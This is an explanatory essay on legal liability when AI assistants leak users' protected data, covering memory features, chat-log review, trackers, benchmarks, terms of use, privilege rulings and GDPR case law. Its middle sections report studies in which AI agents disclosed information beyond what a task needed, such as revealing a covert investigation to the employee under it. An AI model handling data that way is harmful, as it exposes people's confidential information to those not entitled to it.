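# Who is to blame when an AI assistant mishandles data a user gave it

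## How an assistant mishandles data, and who is involved

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests written in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. A company builds an app around the model, with a chat window, storage and often connections to the user's email, calendar and files. People type many things into these apps that they would otherwise tell only a doctor, a lawyer or an employer. Much of this is protected information, meaning information covered by law or a duty of confidence, such as health records, personal data, trade secrets and papers exchanged between a client and a lawyer.

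Sometimes information that a user gave an assistant reaches a person who should never have seen it, and someone loses money or a job as a result. Views differ on who should answer for the harm, because the user chose what to type but companies built and installed the system that let it out. Some blame the user, and others blame the company that built the model or the organisation that installed it. Others would divide the blame between them, and a few blame the assistant itself.

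### The parties

Suppose a patient uses a consumer assistant to write a letter to a health insurer, and types in their name and diagnosis. The app keeps them. Some weeks later a stranger sees them, the news spreads, and the patient loses a contract worth $10,000. Call this case A. The patient is both the *user*, who types or uploads the information, and the *data subject*, whom the information is about. The company that built the model is the *developer*. With a consumer assistant the developer also runs the service, so the patient and the developer are the only parties.

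In case B, a clerk at a clinic asks the clinic's assistant for the patient's insurance letter. The assistant asks for the patient's name and diagnosis, which the clerk types in. It keeps them and later shows them to a stranger, such as someone using the same assistant to book an appointment. The patient loses the same $10,000. The clerk is the user and the patient is only the data subject. The clinic is the *deployer*, an organisation that provides an assistant for its staff or customers to use, and the developer supplies the model.

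### Asking, keeping and disclosing

The clinic's assistant asked for the diagnosis, kept it, and then disclosed it, and each of these steps can be wrong by itself. The request looks harmless because an insurance letter probably does need a diagnosis, whereas a request for the patient's whole medical history would not look harmless. The assistant kept the diagnosis even though it finished the letter within a minute and the clinic has its own records. Disclosure causes the harm, but an assistant cannot disclose data it never collected or has already deleted, so the first two steps also matter in working out who could have prevented the loss.

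Whether a disclosure is wrong depends on who receives the information and why. Most researchers who measure leaks use Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it departs from the norms of the setting it came from. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory in five terms: the sender, the recipient, the data subject, the type of information, and the principle that governs how and why it may pass. For example, a clinic may send a patient's diagnosis to an insurer, but showing it to a stranger would break the norms under which the patient shared information with the clinic.

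### How typed text reaches someone else

A language model retains nothing of an exchange once it has answered, which is why Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, an opinion column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls such models "stateless." For the text to reach somebody else, something around the model has to store or send it, or the developer has to train a model on it.

Memory features are one such store. The app saves what the user typed and what the model answered, often as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when passages have similar meanings. When a new request arrives, the app searches the store for similar passages and adds them to the text the model reads, without showing them to the user. The model then draws on them in its answer. If the clinic's app keeps one store for everybody, or fails to limit the search to the right person's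 entries, a stranger who asks about insurance letters may get the patient's diagnosis in the reply. Deleting data is hard because, as Zweifel-Keegan points out, the store comes to hold inferences and fragments of old conversations alongside the original text.

Separately from any memory feature, the company may keep logs of whole conversations, and people read some of them. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, confirmed that it also uses human review. Hiding usernames would do little to protect the patient in case A, whose name is in the letter itself and would stay visible unless the filter removed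 it.

A company can also expose chat logs by leaving a server open. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) describes a storage folder of the AI service 302.ai that exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 AI chat logs. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found the folder, and nobody has confirmed that anyone with bad intentions accessed it before they did.

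Data can also leak less noticeably, through the web page around the chat. Chatbot sites, like other commercial sites, embed scripts from outside firms for analytics and advertising, and a script that can read the page can read the conversation. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 chatbot platforms and traced each outgoing piece of data to the user's action that triggered it. Of these platforms, 21 sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent users' exact prompts. Many also sent the trackers the user's email address, which ties the conversation to a person. Even a title, such as "Insurance letter for epilepsy", could then reveal that person's medical condition.

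Training can also expose a user's data, though more slowly. Where the service's terms and settings allow it, the developer adds users' chats to the text a model learns from. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts that text better, and the model can end up able to reproduce some passages exactly or nearly so, which researchers call memorisation. Another user's prompt may then bring such a passage out. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) cites earlier findings that memorisation depends on how often a passage recurs, how much context the prompt supplies and how large the model is. A diagnosis that one clerk typed once is therefore less likely to be memorised than a passage that thousands of web pages repeat.

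Memorisation is also hard to prove. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows this with a deliberately silly test that asks models to repeat a passage. Capable models repeat text they never trained on just as well as training text, because they are copying the prompt. A patient who wanted to blame training would have to show that the diagnosis came from the model itself and had not entered the conversation some other way.

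When a user presses the button to share a conversation, the app makes a web page of it that anyone with the address can open. In July 2026 such pages from Claude turned up in Google's results. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* put the number at 200 or more. *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (Horne, 2026) reported Anthropic's reply that it had given search engines no list of the pages, which suggests that users had posted the links publicly themselves. Unshared chats were unaffected. Even so, a user who sends a link to one colleague may not expect a search engine to find it.

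The last route doesn't require a leftover store. An assistant that can act as well as answer (an *agent*) reads the user's files and sends emails or calendar invitations on the user's behalf, and it may include more information than the task calls for. In a trial by Staab and colleagues, an agent asked to schedule a termination meeting revealed a covert investigation to the employee about to be dismissed. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that included material from a candidate's background check in an update to a hiring manager. In both cases the agent was entitled to read the information but sent it to the wrong person.

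### How often assistants leak

The measurement closest to the clinic comes from *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), which studied systems shared by a whole team. The researchers wrote 265 workplace scenarios, some about discharging hospital patients. In each, team members hold different facts, and the system has to reach a decision for one of them. The researchers labelled every fact by whether the decision needs it and which people may see it, and they made sure each scenario had a correct solution that leaked nothing. They ran eight models three times on each scenario, with an instruction to put privacy first, and counted a fact as leaked if it leaked in any run.

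When each person had a separate agent and the agents exchanged messages, between 10% and 34% of the facts that a colleague should not have seen reached that colleague's agent. (A single agent serving everybody scores 100% by definition, since it holds all the facts and every user can question it.) Memory raised the rate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the researchers examined most closely, it was 15% to 28% without memory, depending on how firmly the prompt stressed privacy, and 36% to 50% with a memory that the agents partly shared. Memory also helped the agents gather considerably more of the facts they did need, so a clinic would have a good reason to switch it on.

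These figures do not transfer directly to case B. The people in the scenarios are cooperative colleagues, while the stranger in the clinic case is an outsider. The memory in the scenarios also lasted for only one run, not for weeks as it did at the clinic. Human annotators agreed with the labels for who may see what about 81% of the time, so some of the leaks are debatable. Still, the leaks happened even though nobody in the scenarios was trying to extract anything.

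Tests of agents that send messages to outsiders support the same conclusion. Staab and colleagues gave six models 5,873 tasks in a simulated mailbox, calendar and notebook, and the models leaked something in 10.5% to 31.9% of them. Between 86% and 92% of the leaks came in tasks that the agent otherwise completed properly, so users may see no sign that anything went wrong. Adding a plain instruction to protect privacy helped little. In the three models tested with it, the share of leak-free tasks changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and in one of them it fell.

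Guo and colleagues report far higher leak rates, with 12 agents leaking data in 32.5% to 94.4% of 936 tasks. They kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use, and the differences between agents are more informative. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks inside one company's agent software and 43.6% inside another's, so the software around the model matters as well as the model. The agents also leaked some kinds of information more than others, on average 84.7% of personal preferences but 17.1% of credit-card details. They broke the American health-privacy rule less often than broad rules on personal data, so a diagnosis is probably among the better-protected information a clerk can enter.

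At the low end, *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller, openly available models gave away roughly 1% to 5% of the details they should have withheld. The models talked in pairs, each with a stored profile of an invented person. A profile held 147 details on average, so a few percent can still mean several facts in one conversation. Lengthening the conversation from one turn to six raised the rate by up to three times.

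### What changes between case A and case B

In case A, the patient typed in the details that leaked, and the developer will point this out. Many legal systems reduce a victim's compensation when the victim's own carelessness contributed to the loss, so the patient may recover less than the full $10,000. In case B, the patient gave the details only to the clinic, as patients have to, so the patient's compensation would not be reduced for carelessness. Any carelessness in typing in the details was the clerk's, and the clerk may be sued along with the clinic and the developer.

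A single conversation can involve both cases. If the letter in case A mentions that the patient's sister has the same inherited condition, the leak is case A for the patient and case B for the sister. Researchers call this interdependent privacy, and *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models protect information that involves several people.

A claim for the $10,000 may rest on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that causes foreseeable harm. The patient would then have to show that somebody was careless, for instance that the clerk typed in more than the letter needed, or that the developer let one person's stored details appear in another person's session. Under strict liability, which is liability for harm without proof of carelessness, the patient would still have to prove the leak, the loss and whatever else the particular rule demands, but a defendant could not avoid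 liability by showing how careful it had been.

Data protection law distinguishes a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data and answers for that use, from a *processor*, which handles the data only on a controller's instructions. In case A the developer is the controller because it runs the service and decides what happens to the chats. In case B the clinic would ordinarily be the controller, and the developer would be its processor as long as it followed only the clinic's instructions. If the developer also trained its next model on the clinic's letters for its own benefit, it would be a controller too by this definition, because it would be deciding why to use them. Being a controller also brings duties. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects the data has the duty to inform users (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly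 reading real ChatGPT conversations*).

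## The view that the user should answer

One view holds that the user who typed the information should bear the loss. An unannounced merger and a scene from an unfinished novel both reach the developer as text, and only the user can tell which is secret. The user can also easily take precautions. A patient, for example, can ask for an insurance letter with the name left blank and fill it in afterwards in a few seconds. A developer that wanted to catch every secret would have to inspect everything its users type, which many users would consider intrusive.

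The patient in case A also chose to use an assistant, and accepted the developer's terms before typing anything. If developers had to pay whenever a secret got out, they would be insuring users against risks that developers cannot see, and they would presumably charge every user for it or refuse to help with sensitive letters.

The argument from knowledge works better for some secrets than for others. Software cannot detect that a merger is unannounced, but it can often recognise a diagnosis or a card number. The low leak rate for card details in Guo and colleagues' tests fits this.

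### What the terms of use provide

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines what users accept in the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT, as they applied to a customer in the EU. The study used copies of 21 documents archived on 6 November 2025. Two annotators separately answered 59 questions about each service's terms, and a colleague with experience of legal terms settled their differences.

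All six companies made users solely responsible for what they type, and liable for it. None accepted any liability for inputs. They treated outputs the same way, although the developer alone controls the model that produces them. No company explained how users were supposed to meet these responsibilities. All six also reserved the right to share inputs with third parties, and only Mistral, the French company behind Le Chat, listed those parties in detail.

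Pandit and colleagues criticize this arrangement but concede that, on a generous reading, the clause on inputs is fair, because users alone decide what to type. The clause also protects the developer less than it seems to, because it deals mainly with complaints from outsiders. If a user pastes in a colleague's medical file and the colleague sues the developer, the developer can try to pass the claim on to the user. The patient in case A is suing over their own loss, so the developer would have to rely on the disclaimers in the terms instead. Five of the six companies offer the service "as is", and none promises that it will work reliably.

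### The consent defence in court

OpenAI has made the argument from accepted terms in court. Amargo Couture, a Californian, sued the company in May 2026. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google* (2026), she says that she typed questions about her health and finances into ChatGPT and that tracking code on the site passed them to Meta and Google in real time. Bekos and colleagues traced similar transfers on many chatbot sites. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) relies on federal and Californian wiretap statutes and on the privacy right in California's constitution. Consent is a defence to wiretap claims. The federal statute generally requires only one party to the conversation to consent, whereas California requires all of them to.

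OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the suit in July (Shopifreaks, *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit*, 2026). Couture rewrote her complaint before Judge Marilyn Huff could rule, and OpenAI asked again on 19 August. It argued that her consent bars all her claims, because its terms and privacy policy "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). The new complaint contrasts OpenAI's policy with its marketing, which in January described ChatGPT as a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult every day. OpenAI replied that its policies warn users that prompts may go to vendors and service providers, with no exception for health or money (Shopifreaks, *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit*, 2026).

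So the main question is whether a person who reads "vendors and service providers" would understand that Meta and Google might receive a question about an illness. The federal appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Huff considered a similar question in *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), a case about data that the Chrome browser sent to Google. It held that the test is what a reasonable user, not a lawyer, would understand from the company's disclosures. OpenAI therefore has to show more than that Couture clicked "agree". Pandit and colleagues note that OpenAI's European terms exclude the privacy policy from the contract. This does not defeat the defence, because consent need not be contractual, but it makes what users understood more important.

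Press coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling on the motion. The defence can succeed, though. In September another federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action accusing Meta of capturing users' voiceprints. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that the judge found the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his personal data when he opened his account. That plaintiff objected to Meta's own use of his data, whereas Couture objects to OpenAI passing hers on, and consent is easier to infer in his case.

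A second suit against OpenAI focuses more on what the company led users to believe. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes two users' claim that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations while outside firms reviewed millions of chats. If they can prove that, a sentence in the privacy policy may not establish consent.

### The third-party doctrine

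The idea that people who hand over information accept the risk that it will spread is older than chatbots. In American constitutional law it is called the third-party doctrine. The Fourth Amendment normally requires the police to get a warrant before they search private papers, but people generally lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to extend the doctrine to a week or more of phone-location records, partly because people do not really choose to share them.

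Chats are hard to place among these cases. The user types them on purpose, much as the caller in *Smith* dialled the number. But they also contain what the user was thinking, and a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the police need a warrant for the contents of emails stored with a provider. One objection to the email comparison is that an email provider only carries the message to someone else, whereas the chatbot company's own software reads and answers it.

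One federal court has leaned towards blaming the user. In January 2026 a judge handling the copyright suits against OpenAI decided that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats that they "voluntarily disclosed" and that the company keeps in the ordinary course of business. *The Washington Post* found chats used as evidence in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

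However, the doctrine concerns what the government may obtain, not whether a company owes its customers compensation. Even if the police can get a customer's records from a bank without a warrant, the bank may still have to pay the customer if it shows the same records to a stranger.

### Whether typing a secret gives it up

The question comes up more directly when people discuss a lawsuit with a chatbot. Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer from the other side, and a client who shows them to an outsider usually loses the privilege. A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit. If typing into an assistant counts as telling an outsider, users give up their secrets by typing them, much as the user-blaming view supposes.

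Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, used Claude to work out his defence after learning he was a target of the investigation. His lawyers had not asked him to. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the chats, and Judge Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read them. Attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and the chats were not confidential. Under its privacy policy, Anthropic collected what users typed, trained on it and could pass it to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff added in a footnote that even if Heppner had typed in things his lawyers told him, he had waived the privilege by sharing them with Claude and Anthropic. The work-product claim failed because neither the lawyers nor anyone acting for them had prepared the documents. Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had told Heppner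 to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion. Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the case. Judge Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, refused because the demand came too late, had little to do with the dispute, and in any event sought Warner's work product. She had not waived that protection by using ChatGPT, because only disclosure to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one, would do so. He wrote that such programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators somewhere in the background.

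The two judges plainly disagree on whether someone who is not a lawyer, acting alone, can create work product, partly because they applied different rules. Patti relied on the federal rule for civil cases, which covers documents that "another party or its representative" prepares, whereas Heppner's was a criminal case. The judges disagree less about waiver than they appear to. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out that Patti did not decide anything about attorney-client privilege. He also cited earlier cases in which telling any outsider forfeits that privilege, so a later court could follow both judges on this point. They still differ on what a user does in typing a prompt, since Rakoff saw Heppner as telling Anthropic something and Patti saw Warner as using a tool to think.

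Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) compares chatbots to the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis. A lawyer's searches there can reveal a whole strategy, yet courts did not treat them as a waiver of privilege merely because an outside company processed them. NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* supports Rakoff, arguing that a chatbot takes part in a conversation. The database comparison seems the stronger of the two when the company promises not to train on or disclose what it receives, and much weaker when it reserves the right to do both. Rakoff relied on Anthropic's policy as well as the fact that Claude belongs to someone else, so his reasoning may not apply to a business contract with stricter promises.

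Later American rulings have mostly favoured the user on work product. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), Judge Dominguez Braswell in Colorado protected the AI-assisted preparation of another man without a lawyer, although the man had to say which tool he used (Kirkland & Ellis, *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI*, 2026). Reed Smith's *Think Before You Prompt* notes that this does not settle the position of a company employee who uses AI without a lawyer's direction. In June 2026, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court considered a similar situation under Texas rules. After reading the chats privately, he held that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations can be work product (Foley & Lardner, *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts*, 2026). *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a New York court reached a similar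 result within days.

A Dutch judge agreed with Rakoff on confidentiality. In a case where a suspect had used ChatGPT to draft a message to his own lawyer, the Rotterdam court held on 12 June 2026 that typing information into ChatGPT can amount to disclosing it, because OpenAI stores the text and may use it for purposes such as training. The chats went to the prosecutor. The law firm CMS notes that the Dutch Supreme Court had protected documents intended for a lawyer even before anyone sent them, but the Rotterdam judge thought that passing the text through ChatGPT first removed that protection. Another court could decide otherwise, though CMS thinks the ruling may well survive an appeal.

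These judges decided whether an opponent could see the chats, and did not have to decide who is liable when a company leaks them. Heppner's chats reached the government through a search of his home, without any mistake by Anthropic. The rulings therefore support the claim that a user who types a secret takes a risk with it, but they do not show that the company is free to be careless with it afterwards.

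### When the user is a professional

The view that the user should answer is much stronger when professionals type in secrets that belong to other people, as they often do. A lawyer owes clients a duty of confidence regardless of a software company's terms. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association told lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what people type. It also told them to read the terms and privacy policy of any AI tool they use, so not having read the terms is a poor excuse.

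The UK's Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, went further in a case about false legal citations. It said that a lawyer who puts client documents into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, and so breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. Closed tools, it said, do not carry the same risk. These remarks were not necessary to the decision, and they are overstated, because text typed into ChatGPT goes to OpenAI and the public sees it only if the user shares it or something goes wrong. Rakoff's narrower point, that the company has reserved the right to pass the text on, is a sounder reason for treating the upload as a breach.

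American judges have also begun to restrict what people upload, holding them to account for other people's documents while letting them use an assistant for their own thoughts. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) describes a court order that barred open AI tools for all the material the parties exchanged before trial and required closed, secure ones. ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Judge Dorfman protected the Texas executive's chats but then ordered him to identify every document from the other side that he had fed into ChatGPT. Even Patti, who had little patience with Gilbarco's demands, checked that there was no evidence of Warner uploading confidential documents.

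A professional who breaks the duty is responsible to the client. The company that then exposes the documents may also be liable, because the professional's breach does not entitle it to show them to anyone else.

### Terms that few people read

Blaming users because they accepted the terms assumes that they read and understood them. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 people signed up for an invented social network. About 74% skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses under which they would share data with the US National Security Agency and hand over their first-born child as payment. Reading the terms doesn't guarantee understanding them either. In the study by Pandit and colleagues, two annotators per service looked for answers to a list of specific questions, and they still disagreed 86 times across 354 questions.

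Defenders of the view reply that courts generally hold people to contracts they did not read, because a business could hardly deal with millions of customers if each could escape by saying they hadn't read the terms. Users might also be expected to know by now, without reading anything, that a chatbot company keeps their chats. But developers can also expect users to share confidential data. Couture's complaint cites a 2023 report by the security company Cyberhaven that 11% of what employees paste into ChatGPT is confidential. A developer that expects this cannot easily treat each disclosure as the user's mistake alone.

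The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 gives consumers a further argument. Under the directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. In 2018 and 2019 a Paris court used such rules to strike out large numbers of clauses in the terms of Twitter, Google and Facebook, after suits by the consumer group UFC-Que Choisir.

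Pandit and colleagues argue that the chatbot terms are open to the same attack because the user carries all the liability, while the developer controls the model, the filters and the hidden instructions added to each prompt, and promises nothing about quality. They call only one clause unfair outright, DeepSeek's, which subjects European customers to Chinese law alone. They call the rest potentially unfair, and no court has yet ruled on the clauses they studied. Their case is stronger against the disclaimers and the liability for outputs than against the liability for inputs, which the user does control. European data protection regulators have separately rejected clauses that shift responsibility for inputs to users.

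Striking out a term would remove an obstacle to the patient's claim, but the patient would still have to show that the developer broke some legal duty.

### What the view implies for cases A and B

In case A this view does help the developer, but how much the terms help depends on who the stranger was. If the stranger was a contractor who reviewed chats, and the privacy policy mentioned such reviewers, the developer could argue that the patient had agreed to the review, as OpenAI does in Couture's suit. If the stranger was another customer who saw the diagnosis because of a fault in the memory feature, the patient never agreed to that. The developer would have to rely on its disclaimers, which a European court might refuse to enforce. A court could still reduce the award because the patient did not leave out the name.

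In case B the patient typed nothing and accepted no terms, and the clerk could not consent for the patient by clicking a button at work. The patient's sister in the mixed case is in the same position. If the user must answer, the blame falls on the clerk, who typed the diagnosis because the clinic's own assistant asked for it. The clerk had a duty of confidence, but would have broken it only by typing more than the job required or by using a tool the clinic had forbidden. The clinic chose the assistant and signed the contract with the developer. If that contract makes the customer responsible for inputs, the developer will try to pass the patient's claim to the clinic. The EU's directive on unfair terms would not help the clinic, because it protects only consumers.

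## The view that the developer should answer under data protection law

Another view holds the developer responsible because it decides what happens to the data after the user enters it. In case A the patient decided what went into the letter, but the developer decided that the app would keep it, for how long, and whose requests could retrieve it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, assigns responsibility based on decisions like the developer's. Article 4(7) defines the controller as whoever determines the "purposes and means" of processing personal data, alone or with others. A controller needs a legal ground for using the data, may collect only what it needs, must keep the data secure, and must be able to prove that it has met these requirements.

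The law holds the controller responsible for mostly practical reasons. The controller can change how the system works, and it gains from using the data. A data subject, like the patient in case B, may never deal with the company and so have no chance to bargain for better treatment. A developer that decides what happens to chats remains a controller even if its terms make users responsible for what they type, because the test for being a controller depends on facts rather than labels. It also can't avoid responsibility by moving abroad, because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

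### What a victim has to prove

Article 82(1) of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" from an infringement of the regulation a right to compensation from the controller or processor. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a claim against Austria's postal service, which had guessed at a man's political sympathies without his consent. As JD Supra's *Compensation claims under the GDPR* explains, the Court held that compensation requires an infringement, damage, and a causal link between the two, so an infringement alone is not enough. Germany's highest civil court has since repeated this point, according to Arpali (2026) in *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non Material Damages*.

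In case A the infringement would most likely be a failure of security. Article 32 requires measures appropriate to the risk, and a memory feature that shows one customer's diagnosis to another seems to fall plainly short of that. The developer would have to show that its measures were adequate, so the patient wouldn't have to work out what went wrong inside the app. *Data breach compensation*, by the London barristers' chambers 11KBW, describes this as a presumption that the controller can rebut.

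The lost $10,000 contract is material damage. The patient could also claim for distress or for losing control of the diagnosis. The law sets no minimum level of seriousness for such harm, but the patient has to prove they suffered it. Awards for it can be very small. In a 2024 case about data that outsiders had scraped from Facebook, the same German court suggested about €100 for loss of control alone.

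Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The patient needs evidence that the client cancelled because of the diagnosis, and that news of it came from the developer's app rather than from the insurer or a relative.

Once the patient has proved these things, the developer's defence is Article 82(3), which exempts a controller that proves it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The CJEU considered this defence after hackers published data that Bulgaria's tax authority held on six million people. According to Arthur Cox's *The right to compensation under the GDPR*, the Court held that an outsider's involvement did not excuse the authority unless it proved that it was itself in no way responsible.

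It is less clear what exactly a controller has to disprove. Conflict of Laws' *One, Two, Three, Fault?* traces a shift between two judgments that the CJEU gave a few days apart in December 2023. In the Bulgarian case, the Court described the defence as proof that the controller's breach did not cause the damage, so a controller whose breach caused the harm is liable however careful it was. In the second case, about a body that writes medical reports for Germany's health insurers, the Court held that liability depends on fault, which the law presumes until the controller disproves it. The later version falls short of strict liability, since a developer could escape by proving that it had been careful, but it is still much better for the patient than an ordinary negligence claim.

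The appearance of the letter on a stranger's screen caused the damage in case A, and the patient had no part in that. The developer would probably answer that the patient put the name in the letter. That choice might affect the amount of compensation, which is a separate question from liability.

In case B the clinic is the controller and the developer is its processor. Article 82(2) makes a processor liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Article 32 imposes the duty of security on processors too, so the developer could be liable for breaching it. If the developer's memory feature mixed up two people's entries, the patient could probably sue both companies. Each would owe the whole sum, and whichever paid could recover the other's share.

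### The taskforce on predictable inputs

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, several national regulators opened investigations into OpenAI. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes all the EU's national data protection authorities, set up a taskforce to coordinate the investigations. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) describes them as directed against OpenAI "as controller".

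The taskforce considered the clause that makes users responsible for their inputs. It concluded from the GDPR's principle of fairness that a controller may not pass the risks of its business on to data subjects. It added that a company that opens ChatGPT to everyone has to expect that people "will sooner or later input personal data". If those inputs become part of the model and come out when someone else asks the right question, the taskforce said, OpenAI remains responsible and should not argue that its rules prohibited the input. *Data subjects as controllers*, by Moerel and Storm, quotes the passage in full.

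The argument is persuasive because a ban in the terms of use doesn't stop users from entering the data it forbids. A developer that knows people will type in diagnoses but builds the service as though they won't has made a design choice. The taskforce had training in mind, but its reasoning also applies to a company that builds a memory feature or hires people to read logs, since that company can just as easily predict that people will type in diagnoses.

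Under the taskforce's reasoning, a company can't hand its own duties to users, but that doesn't make it responsible for everything a user does. Someone who steals a neighbour's medical file and pastes it into an assistant has still done wrong.

The report also carries less authority than a ruling. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* stresses that it contained only "preliminary views" on investigations that ran from November 2022 to February 2024. GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* notes that the taskforce had yet to examine the measures OpenAI proposed. Companies don't seem to have felt bound by the report, since eighteen months later all six sets of terms that Pandit and colleagues examined still made users solely responsible for what they typed.

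### Russmedia and data that somebody else posted

In December 2025 the CJEU went further, in a case that did not involve chatbots. Russmedia owns publi24.ro, a Romanian classified advertising site. On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other sites had already copied it. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the first Romanian court awarded her €7,000, the second found for Russmedia because it merely hosted what its users posted, and the third asked the CJEU for guidance.

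The CJEU held that Russmedia and the anonymous advertiser were joint controllers of the woman's data, although Russmedia had neither written the advertisement nor known what it contained. Woods (2025) explains the reasons in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*. Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms let it copy, modify and pass on anything users posted. It also decided how advertisements would spread and allowed people to post them anonymously. Joint controllers need not make decisions together, and one may bear more of the responsibility than the other.

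The Court then held that, before publishing, marketplaces must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, a category in Article 9 of the GDPR that includes health and sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, they must refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception in Article 9 applies. They must also take measures to prevent other websites from copying the advertisements. Marketplaces cannot avoid these duties by relying on the EU's rules protecting hosts, which had won Russmedia its appeal. The full ruling is in *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA).

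Russmedia did not become liable for every copy, however. Korpisaari (2026) points out in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* that a platform must have the chance to show that its security measures were appropriate. She adds that the Court did not decide when copying by others breaks the chain of causation, which matters to anyone claiming compensation for data that has spread. The CJEU only interprets the law, so the woman's claim went back to the Romanian court.

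### From public advertisements to private chats

A developer that runs a consumer assistant stores the chats and decides what to do with them, so one hardly needs *Russmedia* to show that it is a controller. The judgment matters more when the developer argues that the data came from somebody else. Russmedia had a stronger form of that argument than most chatbot companies will ever have, because the person who posted the data was malicious and anonymous and the company acted within the hour, but it was still a controller.

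Some of the Court's reasons fit chatbots well. All six companies in the study by Pandit and colleagues reserved a right to share inputs with third parties, much as Russmedia did with advertisements. The weight the Court gave that clause is uncertain. Korpisaari and the law firm Reed Smith both think that a platform with narrower rights over its users' content might not be a joint controller, while Woods thinks any one of the Court's factors might be enough. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had wanted to ignore terms that a company never acts on. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) criticises the Court for rejecting his approach with little explanation.

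The duty to check before publication carries over much less easily, because nobody publishes a private chat. Russmedia made the woman's data available to the whole internet, and the Court worried that she might never get it back. A developer that stores a patient's letter to an insurer makes it available only to the patient, unless something goes wrong. Korpisaari thinks the four features that decided the case were the sensitivity of the data, the obvious harm, the advertiser's anonymity, and the platform's commercial role in spreading the content. The patient's letter is sensitive, but it is not obviously harmful, and the developer has no commercial interest in spreading it.

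The share button is a closer match to *Russmedia* because it creates a public page, like the shared Claude chats that turned up in Google's results. A court that applied the ruling to such pages could require the developer to look for sensitive data before creating one and to ask whose it is. A user would easily pass that check when sharing a chat about their own illness, but would need their sister's consent to share one about hers.

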